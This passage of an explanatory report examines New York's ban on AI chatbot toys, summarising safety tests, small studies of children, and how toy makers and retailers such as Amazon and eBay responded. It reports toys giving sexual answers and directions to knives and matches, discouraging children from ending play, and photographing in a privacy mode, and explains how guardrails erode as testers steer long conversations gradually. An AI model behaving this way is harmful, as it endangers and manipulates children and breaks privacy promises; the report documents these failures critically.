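Much of the research could continue during the ban, because the New York State Senate text does not forbid owning or using a chatbot toy. A university that bought twenty of them before February 22 could let children play with them in its laboratory for the next five years. Researchers in New York could still run a study like the Cambridge one, which Hinduja cites as an example of careful research and which involved only 14 children and one AI toy. In that study, when a 3-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and asked what they should talk about next.

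Following children at home for a year would be harder. Researchers could recruit families who already own the toys, including those who buy one this holiday season, but the children in those families may differ from other children. Parents might buy a companion toy because a child is already lonely, and researchers could then mistake the loneliness for an effect of the toy. Researchers usually avoid this problem with a randomized trial, in which chance decides which families receive a toy. But handing out toys for a trial looks a lot like distributing them, which the ban forbids universities as well as shops to do. Lending them might be treated differently, and the attorney general seems unlikely to sue over an ethically approved trial, but a cautious university might not want to rely on that.

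The researchers would face a similar problem if they built a safer companion toy to test, because the law also forbids manufacture. They could argue that a prototype that never leaves the laboratory is not a "consumer product" and so falls outside the law's definition of a children's toy. They could also run the same software on a laptop, though children may not respond to a laptop as they do to a plush animal.

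The October law may hinder research more than the toy ban does. Companies that comply with it will have to remove companion features even from toys that families already own, and those are the features researchers would most need to study. A trial in a state or country without such laws would avoid both problems.

Hinduja overstates the case, at least for New York, when he says a sales ban removes the conditions for gathering evidence. By his own account, researchers had learned very little while the toys were freely on sale, so keeping them on sale does not guarantee good studies. But the ban makes the most informative kind of trial legally risky and gives companies less reason to fund one. Lawmakers could remove much of that legal risk with a chapter amendment that exempts approved research from both laws.

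## What tests of AI toys have found

Supporters and opponents of New York's ban cite tests of AI toys, sometimes the same ones. Cross uses PIRG's 2026 results to argue that toy makers cannot reliably control the language models they rent. Miko told Giella that the same report credited it with the "most consistent safety guardrails". The seven toys PIRG tested behaved very differently, so both readings are possible. Adults did the talking in nearly all of these tests. Studies of children playing with the toys are small and found different problems.

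### PIRG's tests of seven toys

PIRG surveys the toy market for hazards every year and first included AI toys in 2025. It published *Trouble in Toyland 2026* on November 17, a week before Hochul signed the ban. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), researchers talked to the toys about dangerous objects and sexual topics, sometimes at length.

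The seven toys were not a random sample. PIRG had already tested at least three of them in 2025 (the Alilo bunny, the Kumma bear and the Miko 3). Retesting them let it look for improvement but made the group less typical of what shops sell. The seven were also a small part of the market, since in November the coalition led by Fairplay counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499.

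| Toy | What PIRG's researchers reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, places to find knives and instructions for lighting a match; filters weakened in longer conversations |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers for the second year, and places to find several dangerous items; filters weakened in longer conversations |
| FoloToy Kumma bear | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
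| Miko 3 robot | Protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation; parents can switch the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok rocket | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo robotic pet | Listened whenever it was on; took photos unexpectedly |

The panda and the bunny gave the most alarming answers. The panda, which costs $120, listed ten places in a home to look for knives. It also explained how to light a match, with a reminder to avoid burns that would not protect a four-year-old. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. The bunny told a researcher where to look for batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, and suggested starting to look for the bags.

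Both toys became less reliable the longer a conversation lasted, probably because of how chatbots work. A toy maker's guardrails usually include written instructions that its software sends to the language model along with the conversation. Those instructions make up much of the text the model receives at the start, but only a small part after forty exchanges, and the next reply depends heavily on the subject and tone of everything before it. A tester who moves gradually from a harmless subject to a sexual one may never send a message that a filter would stop.

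A short test can therefore miss the problem. The panda might have passed if a laboratory had asked it twenty forbidden questions, each in a new conversation. An hour of a child's play is closer to the conditions under which it failed. But Kumma's filters also held in long conversations, so this weakening is not inevitable in AI toys.

### Privacy, goodbyes and parental controls

PIRG's privacy findings depend less on what a tester chose to say. Ropet claims that a setting called Minor Mode stops its robotic pet from taking new photos, but the pet photographed a PIRG researcher while that mode was on. A single photo disproves the claim for the version PIRG tested, and nobody had to use a trick to get it.

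Tests found that the Curio and Ropet toys listen whenever they are on. Any toy that responds to speech has to process sound before it can tell whether someone is talking to it, so the risk to a family depends on what the toy then sends over the internet and who keeps it. Cross told Giella that a toy may pass nearby conversations to its maker, probably to the AI company behind it, and possibly to other businesses after that. She said parents don't know where the data ends up.

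To assess emotional pull, the testers looked at how a toy reacts when somebody wants to stop playing. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which covered PIRG's first tests of AI toys, reported that the toys could have disturbing conversations. Two of the toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage of the report quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Miko 3 did this less often in 2026, but may still do it.

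Parental controls were weak in the first round of tests. None of the toys let a parent cap playing time or require breaks, according to SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*, an article on the 2025 report. The Miko 3 has a switch that turns off its chatbot and leaves an ordinary robot, but this doesn't help a parent who wants the child to have twenty minutes of conversation a day.

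### NBC's plush cat

NBC News ran its own tests in November 2026. The worst result, described in Tangermann (2026), *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, came from the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for storytelling, learning and "safe roleplay" for children aged three and up. The cat described historical massacres to testers in graphic detail and explained a violent sexual crime. NBC had reached almost the same conclusions about other AI toys a year earlier.

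The testers probably raised these subjects, not the cat. Tangermann wrote in November that the cat was "eagerly describing" atrocities, but wrote in a second article, on December 2, that testers had "easily coaxed" the descriptions out of it. The replies in the first article include a definition and a summary of events, which read like answers to direct questions. The difference matters because a toy that introduces a massacre into a bedtime story is much more dangerous to a three-year-old than one that answers a question about it. The cat still failed, since a ten-year-old who has heard about a genocide on the news could ask the same thing and would need a gentler answer.

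NBC also found milder problems without coaxing the toys. Some switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others struggled to spell "apple". These failures won't hurt anyone, but they bear on the claim that a ban would deprive children of educational toys, because a child learning to read is quite likely to ask a toy how to spell a common word.

### When several headlines describe one test

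Late-2026 coverage can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. On December 3, Common Dreams ran a headline about AI toys talking to children about bondage and weapons, with a summary that mentioned privacy risks and disturbing content but did not name the tester. This description closely matches PIRG's results for the Alilo bunny and the Ropet pet, so the article is probably about PIRG's tests and should not count as independent confirmation of them.

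A photo caption in Carley (2026), *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, describes another toy, the Ebloma ILY yeti, as guiding young children to batteries and plastic bags, but does not identify who tested it. The article's summary states that chatbots "engage children in sexual talk", and the Common Dreams headline makes a similar claim. In the exchanges that Daily Voice reports from PIRG's tests, however, the toys were answering researchers. It is reasonable to infer from these exchanges that a toy would say such things to a child, but nobody observed that happening.

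### What does 27% measure?

Unlike PIRG and NBC, Common Sense Media (2026) published a failure rate. Its January risk assessment of toys from Curio, Bondu and Miko found that 27% of the toys' replies were inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. Every product had guardrails for sensitive subjects.

Whether the 27% rate of unsuitable replies would hold in ordinary play depends on what the testers asked. Suppose they asked the toys 100 questions, 60 of them on risky subjects, and all 27 bad replies came from those 60. The toys would then have failed on 45% of risky questions and on none of the others. A child who says 200 things to a toy in an afternoon, two of them about something risky, could expect about one bad reply. If the testers had instead imitated ordinary play and still got 27%, the same child could expect 54.

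The figure is close to the share of PIRG's toys, two out of seven or 29%, that gave both sexual answers and directions to dangerous items. This similarity doesn't confirm either result, because Common Sense Media counted replies while PIRG counted toys. One very bad conversation can be enough to put a toy in PIRG's failing group.

Common Sense Media also found that some companies promote a toy as an always-available companion but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who plays for two hours a day would reach that limit halfway through the month. Anyone can check these terms, and they don't depend on how a tester phrased a question. The organization's summary of the tests also states that the toys "create emotional attachment through deliberate design features". The features are visible, but showing that they produce attachment would require studying children.

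Common Sense Media's advice by age was for teachers as well as parents, Klein reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). A count of unsuitable replies can't establish where an age limit should fall either. The organization's separate reason for a limit is that young children cannot reliably tell an AI from a real person.

### Children playing with the toys

A survey of parents accompanied the January tests. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports a sample of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or younger. The survey is by far the largest of these studies, but it measured adults' hopes and worries.

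In the summer of 2025, University of Washington researchers watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three plush toys from Curio during two sessions on campus. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes the study, which the team presented at a conference on children and design in June 2026. After playing, the children filled in comic strips to show what they imagined would happen if they kept playing with the toys. The researchers chose this method to learn what children expect and fear from a toy, but it cannot predict what the children would do after a month.

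At first the children were curious. They asked the toys their names and tickled their toes, and were disappointed when nothing happened. They were delighted when one toy said its favorite number was seven. But the toys often handled more complicated questions badly, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

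These eight children mainly found Curio's toys annoying, even though the toys remember conversations and tailor their replies, two of the features that most worry the ban's supporters. That is hard to reconcile with either the view that AI toys captivate every child who talks to them or the industry's description of them as helpful learning companions.

However, the result has limits that favor the supporters. All the children were at least six, while the sponsors worry about children under five confusing an AI with a person. The children also played on a university campus with researchers around them, as part of a program that regularly works with children to design and examine technology. That setting may encourage criticism. A lonely child with the same toy in a bedroom might be less critical.

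Much of the children's frustration came from the toys' poor listening and weak answers, and companies are likely to improve both. Language models have become much more capable since the summer of 2025. A toy that understands a child the first time would be less irritating and more useful, but also easier to grow attached to. The toys' flaws may have protected the children in this study from the attachment that the ban's supporters fear.

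Aayushi Dangol, who co-led the study, still warned parents that the toys can give wrong answers, flatter children too much or manipulate them into attachment. The account of the sessions supports her point about poor answers. It describes no child who became attached, so her warning about attachment concerns what might happen with longer use.

The Cambridge study that Hinduja cites was about as small but involved younger children. The toy's cheerful reply to a sad 3-year-old is one of the few documented failures with a real child. No adult was trying to make the toy fail, and a tester with a list of forbidden subjects would probably have missed the problem.

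Observations of children suggest that the toys often listen poorly and give badly judged replies. The problems found in tests by adults were mostly explicit or dangerous content. Neither kind of study has followed children long enough to show whether the toys affect their friendships, language or mood.

### Do adults ask what children would ask?

PIRG and NBC had good reason to deliberately look for failures, though toy companies could object to that approach. An engineer who tests a crib pushes on the bars harder than most babies would, because some baby eventually will. One failure is enough to show that a toy can fail, regardless of how the tester chose the toy or the question.

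The objection is stronger against some findings than others. A five-year-old could easily ask where the matches are or how to light one, but few children of that age would steer a long conversation toward sexual practices. New York's law, however, covers toys for children up to 12, and many 11-year-olds playing with a friend would try to make a talking toy say something rude. The children in the Washington study insulted their toys within two sessions, which is some evidence that children also test limits, though less methodically than PIRG.

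### How often would a child meet such a reply?

None of the adult tests can show, even approximately, what share of the toys on the market are like this. PIRG found two among the seven it tested. If it had drawn those seven at random from everything on sale, a standard confidence interval for the true share would run from 4% to 71%. PIRG did not draw them at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

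Rare failures are even harder to measure, but they can affect many children. If a toy gave a seriously harmful reply in one of every 1,000 conversations, a child who had one conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of getting such a reply within a year, assuming each conversation carried the same independent risk.

A tester who held 100 conversations with the toy would have about a 90% chance of missing this fault. Even if none of the 100 conversations produced a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a failure. Kumma's better performance in 2026 is good news for families who own one, but a few researchers' conversations with the toy cannot establish that it is safe.

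The small studies of children have the same problem. If none of eight children becomes attached to a toy, as many as 31% of all children still could, assuming the eight are typical.

Individual replies also vary by chance, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. The same question can get a safe answer one time and a bad one the next, so a company that fails once to reproduce PIRG's result has not shown that PIRG was wrong.

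### Results with a short life

Remote updates also make test results outdated. In *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Pendley (2026) warned shoppers that a bear bought in November may change by February. Updates can make a toy better or worse. Kumma failed badly in 2025 and did well a year later, while the Alilo bunny failed both times, even though its maker had announced a review between the two tests.

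The software in AI toys can change before a study of children using them is finished. The Washington team watched children in the summer of 2025 and presented the results almost a year later, by which time Curio could have replaced the model in the toys. A five-year study of one toy could cover several different products sold under the same name.

### Do the failures match what New York banned?

Many of these failures have little to do with the companion features that New York banned. A toy can explain how to light a match without having a memory or asking about feelings, so toys outside the ban could still do it.

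The most shocking test results therefore support a content standard, which the October law partly supplies, more than they support this ban. The findings most relevant to the ban's purpose are the toys that resisted goodbyes in 2025, the 30-hour limits on free companionship, and the design features that Common Sense Media describes. These findings show what some companies have built, but the evidence on how children respond comes mainly from a few hours of observation.

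The companies are in the best position to fill this gap. A maker that stores transcripts could have independent reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, count the harmful replies per 1,000, and repeat the count after each major update. That would come much closer to the rate children encounter than any test by adults. It would also require keeping recordings of small children talking in private, which privacy advocates have good reason to oppose. In CapRadio's report, Curio backed industry standards for both "data minimization" and "independent evaluation", and here the two conflict. Software could avoid the conflict by checking each conversation as it ends, adding any failure to a running total and then deleting the transcript, but somebody would first have to show that it detects replies like the one the sad 3-year-old got.

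## How toy makers and AI companies changed their products

Some toy makers fixed or softened their products between PIRG's tests of 2025 and 2026, before New York had a ban. Their mixed record is the best evidence on whether companies can make these toys safe without one. As of December 6, 2026, news outlets had not reported that Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Alilo or GoLabs had redesigned toys for New York, set a date for ending sales there or withdrawn from the state.

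### The Kumma bear's failure and return

The Singapore company FoloToy sells the Kumma bear for $99. PIRG examined the bear and three other AI toys in 2025. The National (2025) reported that the bear discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. The technology site Futurism reported that it also gave advice on where to find pills and talked about teacher-student roleplay.

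FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily suspended sales of all its products and begun a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to the games industry site 80 Level. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), a record in a database of AI incidents, dates from November 15. No regulator had ordered the suspension. The New York consumer group NYPIRG (2025) noted in a toy safety report that virtually all toy recalls in the United States are voluntary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot automatically order one.

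OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model was then the bear's default, suspended FoloToy's access. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies, Michigan Public reported.

Futurism reported before the end of November that FoloToy had restarted sales, so the audit of its whole range took about two weeks at most. That was enough time to run thousands of automated test conversations, but hardly enough to try the toys with children. OpenAI's suspension also seemed to be over, because the FoloToy web portal where customers choose which AI powers their bear already offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

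Other reports disagree about which AI the bear used. An AFP story published by eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, reports, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In mid-2026 the news site ArcaMax described OpenAI's suspension as indefinite but found the bear on sale with a GPT feature.

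| Period | What powered Kumma | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2025 withdrawal | GPT-4o by default | Futurism |
| Late November 2025 | GPT-5.1 among the customer's options | Futurism |
| After the withdrawal | A chatbot from ByteDance's Coze | eNCA |
| Mid-2026 | A "GPT feature" | ArcaMax |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT | Giella |

These accounts can all be true if FoloToy offers several models at once. FoloToy could also be using an OpenAI model through a reseller, so the GPT feature does not prove that OpenAI restored its access.

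### What fixed the bear?

PIRG concluded in 2026 that FoloToy had fixed the weak guardrails. But Giella reported that PIRG also found it was "now less transparent what AI model is powering its conversation", which makes the fix hard to explain. FoloToy may have added better filters of its own, or the newer model may have been less likely to talk about sex with a child.

Good filters would probably protect a child whichever model the parent picked from the menu. But if Kumma improved because of its model, a parent who picks another one may get a bear that behaves quite differently from the one PIRG tested. A parent who reads that Kumma passed in 2026 therefore cannot tell whether the result applies to their child's bear. Lawmakers could address this without a ban by requiring toy makers to name the model in each toy and test every model they offer.

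An AI supplier may have limited power to pressure a toy maker by withdrawing its models. FoloToy's toys depended on OpenAI's models, but losing them was a much less severe penalty if the company got them back within weeks or could replace them with ByteDance's.

### Alilo promised a review too

Alilo faced similar publicity but did not fix its toy. In December 2025, after PIRG's first tests of its bunny, a spokesperson told NBC News that the company was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". Eleven months later, the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote in its 2026 report, according to Daily Voice.

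PIRG found the same kind of failure in two companies' toys, and both companies promised a review, but only one repaired its toy within a year. Although two cases are too few to explain the difference, they weaken Hinduja's argument that public testing and embarrassment will get toys fixed, since that worked for Kumma but not for the bunny. Kumma's repair also counts against any claim that toy makers can't build effective guardrails.

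### Miko's answer to New York

After Hochul signed New York's law, Miko told Giella that it shared the state's commitment to protecting children, supported clear standards for technology in children's products and was working to comply with state laws. The company did not explain how it was doing so, but it did not oppose the ban, a milder position than the Toy Association's.

Miko also defended the Miko 3, a $300 robot it sells for ages 5 to 10. It said the robot did better than leading general-purpose models on Miko's own child-safety benchmarks. That comparison is a weak test, because the AI companies say they did not design those models for children. Miko also cited its kidSAFE+ COPPA certification. COPPA is the federal law on collecting children's data online, so the certification is better evidence of privacy protection than of whether the robot gives children good advice.

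The robot has improved in ways that matter more for New York's ban. PIRG found this year's version "much less clingy" when someone wanted to stop playing, and parents can switch the chatbot off entirely. PIRG reported these changes a week before the signing, so they weren't a response to it. Miko could have been preparing for the bill, which the legislature had passed in June, but the bad publicity of 2025 would explain the changes equally well.

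The switch probably doesn't make the robot legal in New York, because the toy is still sold with a working AI companion, even if a parent can turn it off. Miko would be more likely to comply if it sold New Yorkers a robot without the companion features. The law still allows simple toys. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) gives the example of a bear that plays a bedtime story when someone squeezes its paw.

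However, removing the companion would undercut Miko's marketing, which calls the Miko 3 a "companion" that helps children express their feelings. Better guardrails don't address the objection to toys acting as companions. In its January assessment, which covered toys from Miko, Curio and Bondu, Common Sense Media rated AI toys a moderate risk on fairness but an "unacceptable risk" on supporting human connection.

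### Curio, Ebloma, GoLabs and Contixo

PIRG considered the guardrails on Curio's Grok rocket strong. It mainly objected that the toy listens to everything said around it while it is on. Curio could largely solve this with a button that a child holds down to talk, which would be much easier than teaching a language model to recognize danger. But the child would lose some of the illusion of talking to a friend, and Curio advertises "endless" conversations with its plush toys.

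U.S. senators were pressing Curio long before the New York law. On February 11, 2026, they asked its chief executive, Misha Sallee, to clarify and add to the company's answers to questions they had sent on December 16, 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026). In another U.S. Senate letter to an AI toy maker, senators asked for the results of any independent testing and whether parents could fully disable data collection and cloud-connected AI. Miko's switch would satisfy part of the last request.

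Ebloma sells its $199 ILY yeti as an AI companion for children who prefer "calm and safe interactions". According to Giella, the yeti produced dangerous and mature content in PIRG's testing, so it was probably the seventh toy in the 2026 tests.

Retailers removed the GoLabs panda and Contixo's plush cat from some stores in November, which is not evidence that GoLabs or Contixo repaired or withdrew anything. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) gives the panda and the Alilo bunny as examples of the toys that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported the removals on November 20, four days before the signing.

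### Mattel's delayed product

Mattel, which makes Barbie, Fisher-Price and Hot Wheels, is much larger than the companies whose toys PIRG tested. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. The two companies planned to release an "AI-powered product" that year but delayed it, according to the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy. The delay came well before New York's law.

Advocates had objected to the partnership before any product existed. In NewsNation's November 2025 report *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Franz said the deal gave her group "extra pause" because companies were releasing AI toys with no regulation or research. PIRG has recommended that companies such as OpenAI and Mattel publish more about their partnerships before products come out, Giella reported.

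Mattel has more to lose than a start-up if something goes wrong with a toy, and more money to spend on testing. It could also avoid New York's ban by making its first AI product for teenagers, since the ban doesn't cover toys for children over 12. California's moratorium would be harder to avoid that way because it covers toys for children under 16.

### How a model for adults reaches a four-year-old

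OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, but that rule applies to people who open an account, and a child doesn't need one to use a chatbot toy. The toy maker is OpenAI's customer and signs up as a developer. It receives a key, a long password that lets its software send text to the model through an application programming interface (API).

Suppose a four-year-old tells the bear that she can't sleep. The maker's software turns her words into text, adds instructions such as "you are a gentle bear talking to a young child", and sends everything to OpenAI with the key. OpenAI's computers check that the key is valid, charge the maker and return a reply, which the bear speaks aloud. Nobody asks the girl's age or applies ChatGPT's age limit, although the model may be the same one that adults use in the app.

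Some toys can connect to ChatGPT itself. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay found one such toy, a plush bunny for ages three and up, Daily Voice reported. The bunny's age range clearly conflicts with the age limit.

An AI provider has a way to detect when its model is being used in a children's toy. It receives the toy maker's instructions along with the child's words, and those instructions often have to mention a child for the guardrails to work. The provider could use software to search for such mentions, as far as its privacy promises to business customers allow. A dishonest maker could leave the child out of the instructions, but the model would then write its replies for an adult.

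### Rules for developers

The rules for developers differ more than the consumer age limits suggest. According to 80 Level, OpenAI prohibits any use of its services "to exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old" and says it monitors developers to enforce this. The rule forbids certain harms but lets companies build products for children. Google's written terms are stricter and prohibit the use of its Gemini API in products for people under 18, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, an article on a March 2026 PIRG report.

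PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT anyway, and it reported that Miko robots and BubblePal, a device for stuffed animals, used Gemini. If Miko still uses Gemini, enforcing Google's rule would cut the robot off from that model in every state, however good its guardrails were. OpenAI's rule would let a well-behaved robot keep using its models, but it depends on somebody noticing when a toy behaves badly. PIRG caught Kumma's bad behavior, even though OpenAI says it monitors developers.

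PIRG tested the sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, Futurism reported. It built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with very little vetting, according to Gadget Review. If AI companies asked at sign-up whether a product is for children, a developer could still lie, but a later suspension would be easier to justify. An honest start-up might learn that it needed a different model.

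Daily Voice reported that Cross blames the providers for leaving "unvetted third parties" to make their models safe for children. If the providers checked who the toy makers were, they could more convincingly defend this arrangement on the grounds that toy makers know their customers best.

Toy makers could still get AI models even if American providers were stricter. The Coze version of Kumma suggests that a maker can change suppliers quickly, and a company can download an openly published model and run it on its own computers, where no provider can cut it off. A state that wanted to control what toys say to children would still have to regulate the toy makers.

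### Two deadlines in eight weeks

Miko and its competitors have little time left to change their products, but they may not need much. Because the conversation runs on remote computers, a software update can remove a toy's memory of earlier sessions or its questions about feelings. A maker could ship the same toy to every state and turn off the companion features for buyers in New York. The absence of announcements in early December is therefore weak evidence of what companies will do by February 22.

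Toys already in warehouses are a harder problem because retailers are not allowed to hold chatbot toys for sale in New York after the start date, and toys in sealed boxes have not been updated. The maker could change the software on its servers before anyone connects the toy, then argue that the toy no longer has a companion. But the box might still describe the toy as a friend who remembers everything, which would give the attorney general some evidence of what the company designed it to do.

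California's moratorium starts before New York's toy ban, on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's rules on chatbot features for minors. The retailer Amazon has already said it won't sell the toys in California once the moratorium applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. A toy maker that removes companion features in late December could be responding to any of the three laws, or to Amazon dropping its toys. Unless the company gives its reasons, nobody will be able to attribute the change to New York's ban with much confidence.

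## What Amazon, Walmart and other retailers did

In November 2026, Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's removed individual AI toys from their online stores. Amazon and eBay went further in early December, after Hochul signed the ban. Amazon removed most AI toys for children around December 2, and eBay banned them worldwide on December 4. New York's law still allowed all of these sales, and neither company mentioned it in the statements that reporters quoted.

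### Removals before the signing

OpenAI cut off FoloToy in November 2025. Despite the bad publicity, Amazon kept selling several other teddy bears that supposedly ran on OpenAI's models, according to Futurism's *No Kidding*.

In 2026, retailers first acted on individual toys. After NBC News contacted stores that sold the Contixo plush cat, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to drop it, Tangermann reported on November 17. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, did not respond and was still offering it that day. It later removed the cat, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*. Smile, which makes another toy that NBC tested, said it had voluntarily withdrawn some products over "inconsistent conversational responses and unintended language switching".

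PIRG's report led to more removals. Belsky reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled toys flagged by PIRG by November 20. PIRG had bought six of its seven toys from Amazon. Belsky did not mention Target, and the Contixo cat is the only AI toy these reports show Target removing.

Removing a listing does not always keep a toy off Amazon, because several outside companies may sell the same product there under their own listings. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, describes a plush bunny that Amazon removed after Alliance 4 Children tested it. The group said the bunny was back within 48 hours under another seller's name, and Amazon then removed it again.

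### The letter to Amazon and eBay

On November 23 the coalition of more than 155 groups and experts wrote to the chief executives of Amazon and eBay, Andy Jassy and Jamie Iannone. Its members included Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children and the early-childhood organization Zero to Three. They had found nearly 30 AI toys on Amazon's British site in late October, in addition to the more than 50 on its American site.

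Much of the coalition's evidence came from the listings. Verghese wrote that many had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. Several listings advertised toys as able to clone family members' voices or track a child's "emotional growth". Little-known outside sellers offered most of the toys.

Because the ages contradict each other, a store that sorts its catalog by age setting would treat such a toy as a product for older teenagers, while a parent who reads the title would buy it for a preschooler. Some sellers may have been careless, but others may have wanted to avoid the checks on products for young children.

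The coalition asked the two companies to:

1. immediately suspend listings of toys with built-in generative AI chatbots if sellers market them to children under 16 or such children are likely to use them;
2. keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe;
3. stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends or emotional companions, and correct contradictory age labels; and
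4. warn customers who already own the toys, and offer them refunds.

It wanted a response by Christmas so it could share the answers with Congress, the British Parliament and parents. Fairplay's announcement of the letter cited California's law and a bill in Congress, but not New York's bill, which Hochul signed the next day.

### Amazon's approval rule

Nine days later, Fairplay announced that Amazon was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots. Giella reported that the affected brands included Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. According to Tangermann, PIRG said that Amazon had removed dozens of toys. By TechSpot's count, PIRG and NBC had tested only ten between them in November, so Amazon probably removed many that neither had tested. It also removed Miko's toys, although PIRG had praised their guardrails. Amazon seems to have acted against the whole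 category, not just the toys that did badly in tests.

Amazon said the brands could return, but a spokesperson said they "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) reported that Amazon would pull all AI toys until they were proven safe, but the company's statement in the same article doesn't promise that.

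Amazon outlined the requirements to reporters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* that brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parental consent where the law requires it and let parents control a child's activity and data. Arntz (2026) writes in *Sex, drugs, and knives* that brands must also provide content filters and let parents review and delete what a toy has stored.

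Amazon doesn't require advance approval for most products. AI toys are now in the same screening tier as fire extinguishers, car tires and life jackets, TechSpot reported. Depending on the product, sellers in that tier can qualify by carrying extra liability insurance, paying for third-party tests or testing their goods on an ongoing basis.

It is unclear which of these Amazon will accept for AI toys. The choice matters because insurance helps pay a family after something has gone wrong, while a third-party test with long conversations might have caught the GoLabs panda before anyone bought it. It is also unclear who will judge whether a filter is good enough, whether a toy must qualify again when its maker changes the language model, and whether any brand has passed so far. Franz told Giella that Amazon should make the process transparent and involve experts on child development in designing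 it.

The requirements that reporters describe don't address emotional attachment. A robot could have excellent filters and full parental controls and still remember a child's worries and ask about them the next morning. Amazon could approve that robot even though New York will ban it. The requirement to let parents review data also carries a risk, because makers have to store conversations for parents to read them. Bondu, another maker of AI plush toys, exposed about 50,000 private chats through a web console that anyone with a Gmail account could open, Arntz wrote.

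### What Amazon still sells

AI companions for adults remained on Amazon, and Franz said "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks". She wanted the company to make sure manufacturers were not finding loopholes. The most obvious loophole is the age label. If Amazon relies on what sellers enter, the seller of a plush rabbit could call it a companion for adults and keep the same pictures. New York's law would be harder to avoid this way because a toy's intended age under the law also depends on its packaging and advertising.

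Faisal (2026) reports in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* that the delisting covers only the United States and Canada. If so, the coalition's British members helped win a delisting that does not yet apply in Britain.

### eBay, Walmart and other shops

eBay had not acted when Franz spoke to Giella on December 3. The next day it announced a worldwide ban on toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", Faisal reported. Fairplay welcomed the decision and looked forward to working with eBay to carry it out, according to Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, so the company probably still had listings to remove.

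eBay's ban is stricter than Amazon's rule in that the announcement offered brands no approval process. The word "advertised" should also catch a toy whose title says "for kids 3+" and whose age setting says 16. But "companion" could let some toys through. The seller of a talking dinosaur that forgets every conversation could argue that it isn't a companion, much as its maker could under New York's law.

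Walmart described its position as existing policy. A spokesperson told Giella that the company has controls to block AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, and that it may suspend or drop sellers who break its rules. Yet Walmart's online store carried the Contixo cat until NBC called. The controls may be newer than that listing, or may have failed to block it. The cat may also have met the requirements, which would be the most worrying explanation for parents who rely on them.

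Target's removal of the cat was a decision about one product, not a policy on AI toys. Giella's account of other retailers covers only Walmart and eBay, and it is unclear whether Kohl's or most independent toy shops have changed anything. Grandma's Place in Harlem hosted the signing, which suggests that its owners support the ban, but one shop is weak evidence about the rest. Independent shops can avoid selling banned toys more easily than Amazon can, because they choose their own stock and have no outside sellers to police.

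### Why did they act?

Most accounts credit the tests and the campaign for Amazon's decision. Constantin links it to the November tests and the coalition's letter. Wingfield credits pushback from parents' groups and reports by NBC and CBS. Franz told WSB-TV that Fairplay had pushed Amazon into it, while the station wrote in its headline that the removal came "after Channel 2 investigation", meaning its own tests. Advocates and news organizations both like to show that their work had an effect, so these claims need some caution.

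Arntz correctly writes that Amazon's move "follows" New York's ban in time, but also gives the researchers' findings as background to the new rule and quotes nobody at Amazon on the law. California's law is the only state law that a source connects with Amazon's own plans. KQED reported that Amazon promised not to sell the toys in California during that state's ban. Amazon would hardly need to make a separate promise about California if it meant to keep the toys off sale everywhere, so it probably expects to sell approved toys in other states.

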